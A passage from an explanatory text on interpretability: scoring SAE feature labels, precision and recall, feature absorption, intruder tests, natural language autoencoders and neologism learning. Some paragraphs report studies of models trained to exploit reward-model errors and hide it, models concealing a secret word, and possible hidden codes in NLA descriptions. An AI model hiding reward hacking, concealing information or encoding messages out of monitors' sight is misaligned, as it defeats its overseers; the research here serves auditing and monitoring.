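Here p is a token's share of the total activation. A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is divided equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it stayed low. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many tokens and had high-scoring labels. An average score hides this difference, because a label for one word can score as well as a label for an abstract idea.

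A label can also obscure how simple a feature is. One feature in a partly random network activated on the token "lat" in all its top examples. But its label was "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", followed by a list that included places, people, organisations and time.

Stability between training runs may be a better guide to what a network has learned, since Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable features in a GPT-2 with random weights.

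### Dictionaries with random parts

The dictionary can also be partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a normal language model, Gemma-2-2B, but kept some of each SAE's weights at or near their random starting values. One version had a frozen decoder, so every feature kept its random starting direction. Another had a frozen encoder, so each feature's response to an activation was random apart from a learned cut-off. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each feature's direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

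Researchers labelled 200 features from each SAE and scored the labels by detection, using 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random ones. Labels for the soft-frozen SAE, the random baseline, scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE therefore beat the baseline by only 0.03, though both scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The soft-frozen SAE also matched the ordinary one at causal editing (0.73 versus 0.72). In this test, a researcher transfers feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there.

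The "soft-frozen" SAE is some way from random, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). In this 2,304-dimensional layer, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE could still learn a lot. With a frozen encoder or decoder, causal editing scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.64. But when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows much less change, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

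The label score of 0.87 for the soft-frozen SAE shows that a label can score well even if the feature's direction has stayed close to a random one. This is a problem for naming, because we want the name to refer to the direction, while the score depends on the inputs that activate the feature. The encoder determines those inputs, and in the soft-frozen SAE it could learn freely, so the score doesn't show that random triggers are easy to describe. The frozen encoder is a more direct test of that, and only about 30% of its features had labels that scored above 0.7.

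Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of SAE on artificial data for which they knew the true features. They built activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 true features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and level of sparsity. Some true features were much more common than others, as in real text. All four types accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

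The SAEs failed even though an exact sparse description would be unique. Random directions in 100 dimensions almost always have a spark of 101, well above the 40 needed for 20 active features. The SAEs instead found inexact descriptions that accounted for most of the variance. They recovered almost only the most common features, which is discouraging for an auditor looking for rare ones.

### What a good score is evidence for

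The labels can still be accurate, because language contains real patterns and a random direction in a trained network can respond to one of them. If a feature with a random direction is active on expressions of kindness, "expressions of kindness" accurately describes what activates it. The label becomes misleading when someone concludes that the network has learned to represent kindness with that feature. Heap and colleagues are careful not to claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs.

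Researchers should report label scores next to those of a baseline that suits their claim. A network with random weights tests the claim that training gave the network a concept, and an SAE with random directions tests the claim that the SAE found the right direction. If a company only wants a monitor that flags texts about weapons, the monitor's accuracy matters more than either comparison, and the company can use a random feature if it is reliable.

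### Expert judgments of one dictionary

Baselines reveal a problem with average scores, but they don't identify which labels are bad. Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to diagnose all 16,384 features in one SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Each feature came with example texts, labels from three different language models, and three scores for each label. The researchers sorted the features into five categories:

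- well explained
- missed syntax, where the labels overlook a pattern in the wording
- missed context, where they overlook a topic or tone
- noisy activation, where the examples have no coherent pattern
- incoherent splitting, where two features divide one concept arbitrarily

Splitting is easy to miss when you look at one feature at a time. For example, one feature was active on "station", "static" and other words beginning with "sta", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The label "state" fits the second feature perfectly, so someone who looked only at that feature would not notice that the first one excludes "state".

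The three researchers rated between 45% and 51% of features as well explained. They classified another 43% to 46% as noisy activation, so they traced most failures to the feature rather than the label. If that is right, a better labelling model would fix only a small share of the bad labels.

However, a classifier made almost all of these judgments. Each expert spent about two hours personally assigning final categories to between 85 and 106 features, fewer than one in 150. The classifier learned from those decisions and sorted the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 features that a language model and one of the authors had labelled together. They averaged the F1 score, which combines the share of a category's members that were found with the share of choices that were correct, over the five categories. The experts' own decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the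 classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The 45% to 51% figure is therefore a rough estimate. The finding that bad features outnumber bad labels is somewhat more reliable, because it also holds among the features that each expert judged personally.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues tried a rule that used scores and similarity between features but no human judgment. It passed 58% of the noisy features as well explained and recognised only 10% of them as noisy. An average label score above 0.35 was enough to pass, which is lower than guessing would earn. A stricter cut-off would catch more noisy features but also reject more good ones. The 233 features were also harder than average because the system deliberately showed the experts many ambiguous cases. The 58% is a reason to be cautious about relying on scores, but the rate for a typical dictionary could be quite different.

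Two of the three experts largely ignored the scores, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgment as a result. The labels had more influence. One expert read the phrases on which the three labelling models agreed before looking at the examples, and later reversed three decisions. In one case the models had agreed on "missing". The expert found few matches and marked the feature as badly explained, then noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted".

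### When no phrase fits

All of these methods work worst for features that match no human concept. A labelling model can propose only what it can put into words, and a broad phrase about the topic often scores well.

Suppose a feature is active on some weather reports and not on others, following a pattern that no forecaster has noticed. The labelling model receives a set of weather reports and outputs the label "weather reports". The scorer receives 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random ones, one of which happens to be a weather report. It classifies 99 of the 100 correctly, so the label scores 0.99 even though it leaves out everything that distinguishes this feature from an ordinary weather-report feature.

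The score is high because the random texts are too easy to exclude. If we replace them with 50 weather reports that don't activate the feature, the scorer accepts all 100 texts and the score falls to 0.5. The detection score of the imaginary label "cooking" would likewise fall from 0.8 to 0.4 if the texts about the match, the train, the court and the rain were restaurant reviews. Detection tests should therefore include inactive texts on the same topic as the active ones.

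Agreement between labelling models doesn't help much here, because three models trained on similar text will probably all write "weather reports". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases, so they combine it with scores. But the scorer is also a language model, and in their study it is the same one that wrote some of the labels. It is likely to give the same phrase a high score.

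Experiments like those in SAGE would expose the problem, because many new weather reports would fail to activate the feature. The model could reject "weather reports", but only in favor of another phrase it can already write. If no such phrase works, the feature gets a low score. *SAEExplainer* reports a dip on all three of its measures halfway through the network and suggests that features there are harder to put into words. Its scores can't show whether those features lack a name or a coherent pattern.

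Human judges face the same difficulty. An expert who sees no pattern in a feature's examples will call it noise, whether the pattern is absent or just unfamiliar. On Heap and colleagues' measures, a feature with an unfamiliar pattern would be active on many different tokens and have a poor label score, like the features in their noise control. Telling the two apart requires a test that doesn't depend on a label, such as checking whether people can learn to recognise which new inputs belong with the feature's examples.

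## Measuring how closely an existing word fits

Before deciding that a feature has no name, we have to check whether an existing word fits it. A word fits poorly if it applies to inputs on which the feature is inactive, or if the feature is active on inputs to which the word doesn't apply. These two errors mislead people in different ways, but a single label score tends to combine them.

### Precision and recall

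Precision is the share of the feature's active inputs to which the word applies. Recall is the share of the word's cases on which the feature is active. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that is active only on pets and test it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" has perfect recall, because both dogs activate the neuron, but its precision is only 2/3, because the cat does too. "Animal" has perfect precision but a recall of 1/2. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the two terms the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

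Now suppose that a feature covers 97% of a word's cases but is active on 2.7 times as many tokens as the word applies to. In a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, the numbers might be:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word applies | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Word doesn't apply | 1,730 | 17,270 | 19,000 |
| Total | 2,700 | 17,300 | 20,000 |

Recall is 970/1,000 = 0.97, and precision is 970/2,700 = 0.36. If we test the label by writing new examples of the word, the feature will activate 97% of the time, and the label will look excellent. But anyone who sees the feature activate and concludes that the word applies will be wrong 64% of the time. A monitor makes this same inference when it uses an active feature's label to work out what the text contains.

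The generative accuracy that SAGE and *SAEExplainer* measure is close to recall, so it can't detect this problem. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that scores based on newly generated inputs favour labels that are too specific. Showing people the strongest examples and asking whether the label applies favours labels that are too broad, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

The F1 score combines both measures. Here it is 2 × 970/(1,000 + 2,700) = 0.52. Accuracy would be 91%, mostly because of the 17,270 tokens that involve neither the word nor the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring measures by randomly removing half of a correct label's cases, and then by adding as many wrong cases as right ones. A sound measure's score should fall both times. Five measures clearly passed, including F1 and correlation. But correlation failed when half the sample was drawn from the strongest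 activations, a common shortcut in labelling studies. *FADE* (2025), which scores labels on four measures, found that relying on one measure often gives incomplete or misleading descriptions.

### Features for letters

First letters are a good test of fit because everyone agrees on which words begin with b. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features with the 26 letters on nearly 169,000 tokens from Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary. They used 36 SAEs, giving 936 pairs of SAE and letter. For each pair, they took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. They called it a close match if at least 70% of the tokens that activated the feature began with the letter.

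Only 5% of the pairs were close matches, and choosing the feature with the best F1 instead gave the same figure. In the most common case, 55% of pairs, the feature covered the letter along with many extra tokens. The median recall was 0.97, and the feature covered 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter, as in the table above. The network's activations do contain the information, since a simple classifier trained on them predicted the first letter with 95.8% accuracy, but the SAEs rarely gave a letter its own feature.

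The extra tokens for the b feature include "getBean" and "listBox". Depending on the letter, the features were active on 25% to 90% of tokens with the letter in second place but not first, compared with 3% to 27% of tokens with it in neither place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a typical feature represents roughly "this letter near the start". Most of the tokens a feature missed were not English. The b feature, for example, missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", whose first letter the network encodes only weakly.

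Even "near the start" is a loose description. Zhang and colleagues tried four simple rules, such as "the letter is among the first two letters", and a rule written by a language model. Each had an F1 of only 0.55 to 0.65 on the whole vocabulary.

Some of these descriptions looked much better on held-out tokens, which had played no part in writing the rules. "Contains the letter" scored 0.78, the model's rules 0.73, and "starts with the letter" 0.56. The sample had as many tokens inside the feature as outside it, which made tokens outside it much rarer than they really are. Suppose a broad rule accepts 90% of the tokens that activate a feature and 20% of those that don't. In a sample with 100 of each, it accepts 90 correctly and 20 wrongly, for an F1 of 0.86. In the 20,000-token vocabulary above, it accepts 2,430 correctly and 3,460 wrongly, for an F1 of 0.57. Detection tests that use 50 active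 and 50 random texts have the same weakness.

Zhang and colleagues count a feature as active at any strength above zero, so weak activations may account for some of the extra tokens. They studied spelling in one layer of a small model, so their percentages may not carry over to concepts such as deception. But if features rarely match a concept as clear-cut as a first letter, a claim that a feature closely matches a vaguer concept needs evidence.

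### Exceptions that the label leaves out

A feature can also be inactive on text that fits its label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature for tokens starting with S that had an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", even though the network can spell the word. A different feature, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, was active on that token.

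The "short" feature carried the missing information. Its direction overlapped with the S direction only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as strong on the word "short", so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Removing it from the activation had a large effect on the network's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed only the part of the feature that did not point in the S direction, there was no significant effect.

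They call this feature absorption, and it has the same cause as the "blue square" feature described earlier. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can lower the total strength by using one feature for both the word and its first letter and switching the general S feature off. On artificial data with four independent features, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. When Chanin and colleagues made one feature appear only alongside another, the SAE learned a version of the more general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was present.

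Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The exceptions to a label seem arbitrary to someone reading it, because they depend on which other features the dictionary contains. For example, a feature labelled "deception" could be inactive on one kind of deception that has its own feature.

Zhang and colleagues argue that absorption is usually an overlap between two concepts rather than a specific concept taking over part of a general one. In one of their SAEs, the feature for s missed 682 test tokens that start with s, and a single other feature absorbed 306 of them. That feature responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "isStatic", and only 56% of its tokens start with s. Zhang and colleagues also report that none of the 7,067 absorbing features they found was active only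 where the feature it replaced was active. This is weak evidence, because absorption keeps the two features from being active together. About half of the tokens that activate the absorbing features don't start with the relevant letter, which is stronger evidence.

If they are right, some exceptions are less arbitrary than they look, and a label could include them. That would work for "st", but in one large dictionary a letter had about 79 absorbing features, which is probably too many to list in a label.

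Low recall may have causes other than absorption, and we can measure recall without a word for the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for ten similar ones, without giving it a label. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it, so poor imitation doesn't explain most of the failures. The 6% rate may not apply to a whole dictionary, because Tian and colleagues excluded about four-fifths of the features they sampled, including rare ones.

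### Published labels put to the test

Public databases contain labels that are too broad or too narrow. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined features of Llama 3.1 8B with labels from Neuronpedia. Some labels fit well. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activation was stronger in sentences that were more relevant to coffee.

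Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it while the model was completing a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a "casket" instead. A feature labelled "Morocco" also responded to "morsel" and "morals". One labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" responded when a photographer adjusted the exposure of a picture. In these cases, English has a phrase that fits better, such as "the letters 'coff'", but the labelling model did not produce it.

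Similar labels were also poor at distinguishing features. One layer had five features with labels about coffee, ranging from café culture to drinks such as wine and coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten phrases to fit each label. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly to its own set in only two of the five cases. The "wine and coffee" feature did not activate on "coffee" alone but did activate on "cup of poison".

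The most extreme label, "discussions or mentions of climate change", was for a feature active on almost 97% of all tokens. Such a feature would have high recall for nearly any word.

Ronge and colleagues give these as examples and don't estimate how common such failures are. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *SAEVerbalizer* that Neuronpedia's labels vary substantially in reliability. They trained a model to write labels from a feature's direction alone. Before training it on Neuronpedia's labels, they had a language model check that each label was specific and supported by the feature's examples.

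A label can also be right only within a certain range. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, selected features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and tested them on the same sentence in Serbian. The labels didn't mention any limit by language or script, but features with labels about meaning missed the Serbian version up to four times as often as they missed a reworded English one. Karne warns that choosing features by their response to English and Russian may exaggerate this gap. That selection method can't explain why the features missed Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as in Latin script, since the two versions differ only in their alphabet.

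### Recognising a pattern without describing it

If a feature's strongest examples seem to have nothing in common, the feature might be noise, or it might follow a pattern that is hard to put into words. To tell which, we need a test that doesn't require describing the pattern.

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) defines a feature as interpretable if a person can tell inputs that activate it from inputs that don't, even if they can't say what the difference is. Similarly, someone might recognise a friend's handwriting but be unable to describe it.

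In one test, a judge sees five short texts. Four activate the feature, with the active tokens highlighted. The fifth is an intruder that activates other features but not this one, with some of its tokens highlighted at random. The judge has to pick out the intruder, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose were the human judges for 105 features of a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the feature's strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Language models can do the same job more cheaply, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83. The human scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores for labels but at only 0.48 with detection scores, so a low detection score is poor evidence that a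 feature has no pattern.

The result for a single feature is rough, because each judge saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature. With 20 sets, someone guessing would find eight or more intruders about 3% of the time, so finding eight is reasonable evidence of a pattern. Finding only four, the number expected from guessing, doesn't rule out a pattern, because a judge with a true success rate of 40% would sometimes find that few.

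If people reliably find the intruder but every label fails, the feature has a pattern that no existing word describes. As in a detection test, the intruder has to be on the same topic as the other texts. Otherwise, with the imaginary weather-report feature, a judge could spot a text about football just by noticing that the other four are about the weather.

When people can't find the intruder, the feature may be noise, or it may follow a pattern that people haven't learned to see. The texts in this test were only 32 tokens long, so the judges would also miss a pattern that depends on an earlier paragraph. Paulo and Belrose found that people usually did better than the language models, so there was little sign of patterns that only a machine could recognise. But the judge models had learned from human text and were reading the examples, not the activations.

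### Keep the word, qualify it or leave the feature unnamed

These tests support a simple rule for choosing what to call a feature:

| Decision | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the word | It has high precision and recall on new inputs in their natural proportions, and it also holds up on near misses such as "coffin" |
| Qualify the word | Its errors follow a pattern that a short phrase can state, and the qualified phrase passes the same tests on fresh inputs |
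| Treat the feature as unnamed | No existing word or short phrase passes |

The scores a label needs depend on how it will be used. Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 70% for both measures would allow three in ten activations to mislead a reader. A company that suspends accounts whenever a "fraud" feature is active needs much higher precision. An auditor who is reassured when a "deception" feature is inactive needs high recall, including on kinds of deception that might have their own features.

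A qualification can narrow a word, as in "coffee, tested only in English", broaden it, or apply it to several features together. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase l and another for tokens starting with a capital L, so "starts with L" describes the pair better than it describes either feature alone. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) applies this idea to images by searching for small groups of features that together match an attribute people have marked.

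Qualifying a word doesn't always make it fit well enough. "This letter near the start" describes the extra tokens better than the letter alone, but its F1 is about 0.6, so it would fail the test in the second row. It is a useful hint for someone studying the feature, but a poor name for a monitor to rely on.

An unnamed feature should keep its number, examples and intruder test results. If people can pick out intruders that share the examples' topic, it makes sense to look for a longer description or a new word. If they can't, "no pattern found" is a more accurate entry than "noise", and much more accurate than a topic label such as "weather reports".

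## Describing or coining a name where no word fits

When people can recognise a feature's pattern but no existing word or short phrase fits, a researcher can write a longer description, coin a new word, or refer to the feature by a code. A description uses words readers already know, but it takes longer to read and is more likely to contain a mistake. A new word is short and has no existing associations, but readers have to learn it. A code such as "feature 20,417" can't mislead readers about what the feature responds to, because it gives them no information about it.

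### Turning an activation into text and back

Most of the labelling methods described so far start from example texts, so the label misses any pattern that the labelling model doesn't notice in them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that starts from the activation, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a passage of English instead of a list of feature strengths.

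An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the representation of one token would normally go. It writes four or five short snippets, up to about 500 tokens in total. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only those snippets. It keeps the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned matrix multiplication and offset turn its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

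Training tries to make the squared distance between the two activations small:

‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length one, and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on descriptions paired with the activations it should produce from them. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a closer match between h and ĥ. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

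This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the verbalizer's output became garbled even as the match improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a simpler task, for which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. In the main training run, a penalty then keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of these summaries.

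The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A system that always returned the mean activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 1.0 and the NLA's is 0.3, its FVE is 0.7. The summaries alone got the NLAs to between 0.3 and 0.4. After full training, the NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text still did not capture 20% to 40% of the variance.

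An NLA describes everything in an activation at once, whereas a feature's name has to apply to one direction. One way around this is to have the NLA describe the difference between two activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word. The NLA's descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models. A researcher could do the same with weather reports that activate a feature and weather reports that don't. But a secret word is easier to describe than a feature that no existing word fits.

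### What the descriptions got right and wrong

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. A labelling method that relies on researchers to suggest topics would probably not have produced that idea.

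They also tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the errors of a reward model, which scores a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find the single motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, while auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs turned up features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. This is encouraging for describing concepts that span several features, although the auditor still usually failed.

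The descriptions also contain made-up details. An NLA's description of a couplet about a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation from the context, where it never appeared. Another description, of a text about Korean historical records, named a specific source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking anything important by another method.

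That advice is more useful to an investigator than to someone writing a label. For the imaginary weather-report feature, the NLA would probably get the theme of weather right, but nobody needs to be told that. The reports that activate the feature differ from the others in some specific detail, and NLAs make the most mistakes on specific details. Repetition across tokens would help somewhat, as would comparing descriptions from many different reports.

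The compute required limits how often researchers can use this method. Generating 500 tokens for each of ten examples of every feature in a dictionary of 34 million would take an NLA 170 billion tokens. Researchers would have to save the method for features that already seem important and that shorter labels don't fit.

### Whether a person gets the same meaning

A good match shows that the text contained enough information for the reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information without describing the activation truthfully. They imagine a description with two parts. The first lists words on which the activation occurs, such as "unfortunately", and the second explains the activation as the model's choice to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list. If so, deleting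 the explanation, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not make the reconstruction less accurate.

Retrieval tests have the same weakness, since giving each activation a unique serial number would score 100% without describing anything. Chalnev independently developed a similar method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle from activation to text and back was working, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

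Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a link between reconstruction and truth. Deleting true claims from a description increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that this order is expected if the reconstructor rewards wording that maps close to the right activation, since true claims about a text usually map closest. The deleted claims were also all about the text the model was reading, and none described what the model was doing with it, which is what people most want to check.

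The Claude NLAs made false claims at a roughly constant rate throughout training, although the rate should have fallen if training rewarded truth. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that in three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The paper also identifies information that the training objective can't reward. When a description leaves several activations possible, the reconstructor does best by guessing their average. Suppose an activation were a single number and a vague description allowed anything from −1 to 1. The best guess would be 0. A better description might specify that the number is either −1 or 1, but the best guess would still be 0, so training wouldn't reward the verbalizer for the extra detail.

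A verbalizer could also pass information to the reconstructor through a hidden code in ordinary-looking sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, which is good evidence that the information isn't hidden in the exact wording or order. But these results don't show that a person would understand the text as the reconstructor does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases in which the reconstruction depends on how a claim is worded even though its content is false.

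A stronger test is to edit a description and see how the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but hinted in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. They conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but they point out that the edit would have had the same effect if the activation represented the instructions, or simply a leaning towards some outputs, rather than a belief. Their objection to the word "belief" seems right,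 but the experiment still supports a more modest description, such as "information about which numbers earn a reward".

None of this measures what a human reader learns from the description. A direct test would give people the description and a set of texts on the same topic, and ask which text produced the activation. If the reconstructor did well but people did no better than guessing, the description would identify the activation to the model but not to people. That outcome seems most likely for features that match no human concept.

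Despite these problems, Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. Lindsey (2026) reports this in December's *Interpretability team priorities update*, adding that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Demand for them is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to read. Invented details are tolerable in a monitor if someone checks the transcript before acting on an alarm, but they are riskier in a name because people will reuse it for years without going back to the evidence.

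### The case for a new word

Hewitt and colleagues think that even an accurate description is a poor substitute for a word if people need to discuss the concept often. Chess players say "fork" and "pin" instead of describing the position each time. Words that stay in use also tend to have a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be needed, and "thing" is too broad to convey much. Single words also combine easily, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

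A second argument is that researchers are prone to confirmation bias. They hope to find human-like concepts in a network, so they tend to accept a familiar word once it roughly fits. Hewitt and colleagues add the subscript M to "sentiment" to guard against this. The subscript is easy to add and probably helps among specialists, but people drop subscripts when they talk, and a half-familiar word keeps most of its old associations. A wholly new word would guard against this better, but it would give the reader no hint of its meaning.

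The opposing view is that we already have all the words we need, since we often extend our knowledge by combining them into longer descriptions, and that if we can't describe something in words we know, we don't understand it. Hewitt and colleagues concede that any concept may have some description, "albeit a potentially long and cumbersome one". They object that relying on such descriptions slows communication and leaves people without a short word from which to build new expressions.

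In many cases, this concession reduces the disagreement to one of convenience. The features that track a position in a list have an accurate one-line description, so coining a word would make sense only if researchers repeated that line every day. The two sides still disagree in substance about features with no accurate description, or with one that has too many exceptions to apply. A new word gives people a way to refer to such a feature while they study it, but doesn't explain it. Hewitt and colleagues similarly distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it. They want new words for concepts just beyond what people currently know, and the AlphaZero researchers chose grandmasters as their pupils because they were also looking for such concepts.

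### Teaching a new word to a model

Hewitt and colleagues want models to understand the new words too, so that people can use them in requests. Their method, neologism learning, adds one token to a model's vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. All other weights stay fixed, so the model responds to prompts without the new word exactly as it did before.

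The training data pair each request containing the word with a response to imitate and one to avoid. In their first attempt to learn a word from a machine, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma write several answers to each question and rate them, then used the best-rated answer as the one to imitate and the worst-rated as the one to avoid. They called the word good with a subscript M because it stood for answers that Gemma rates as good. Requests for an "extremely good" response in this sense produced effusive writing, and requests for an "extremely not good" one produced refusals to answer, even though the training data never used the word with "not". Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 for the first kind of response and 3.2 for the second. The gap is small partly because Gemma tends to rate nearly everything 4.

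In a later, larger study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven concepts in a small version of Gemma. Each word had 2,100 training examples built from 700 questions, and its embedding started as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, either "accurate" or "single". They tested each word on 100 new questions by adding "Give me a [new word] answer".

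Their score is the share of the gap that the word closes between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples:

(score with the word − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score)

For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples for one new word averaged 1.2. With that word, Gemma closed 98% of the gap, which works out to answers of about two sentences.

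Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what each word meant, a step they call self-verbalization. Gemma answered a twelve-item questionnaire, with items such as what characterises responses of this kind, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one long description. In a separate test, Gemma listed synonyms. Because a model can invent such answers, they checked them by plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in the request with the description or the synonym and measures how much of the gap it closes.

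| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The averages suggest that a model can use a paragraph of ordinary English to describe most of what it has learned about a word. The paragraph did nearly as well as a new word, but any single existing word captured much less. This gives some support to both sides of the argument about vocabulary.

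Individual results vary more than the averages suggest. For frequent use of "like", the description closed less than a third of the gap, and some of that may be chance, because Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed Gemma using "like" in its answers instead of finding a description of the habit. The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, so it made Gemma's answers worse than the training examples. It told Gemma, among other things, to reply with a random word or a string of characters. A random string and a confident false date are both wrong answers, but they aren't the same concept. Plug-in evaluation compares the size of one effect, so it can't show whether two expressions have the same meaning.

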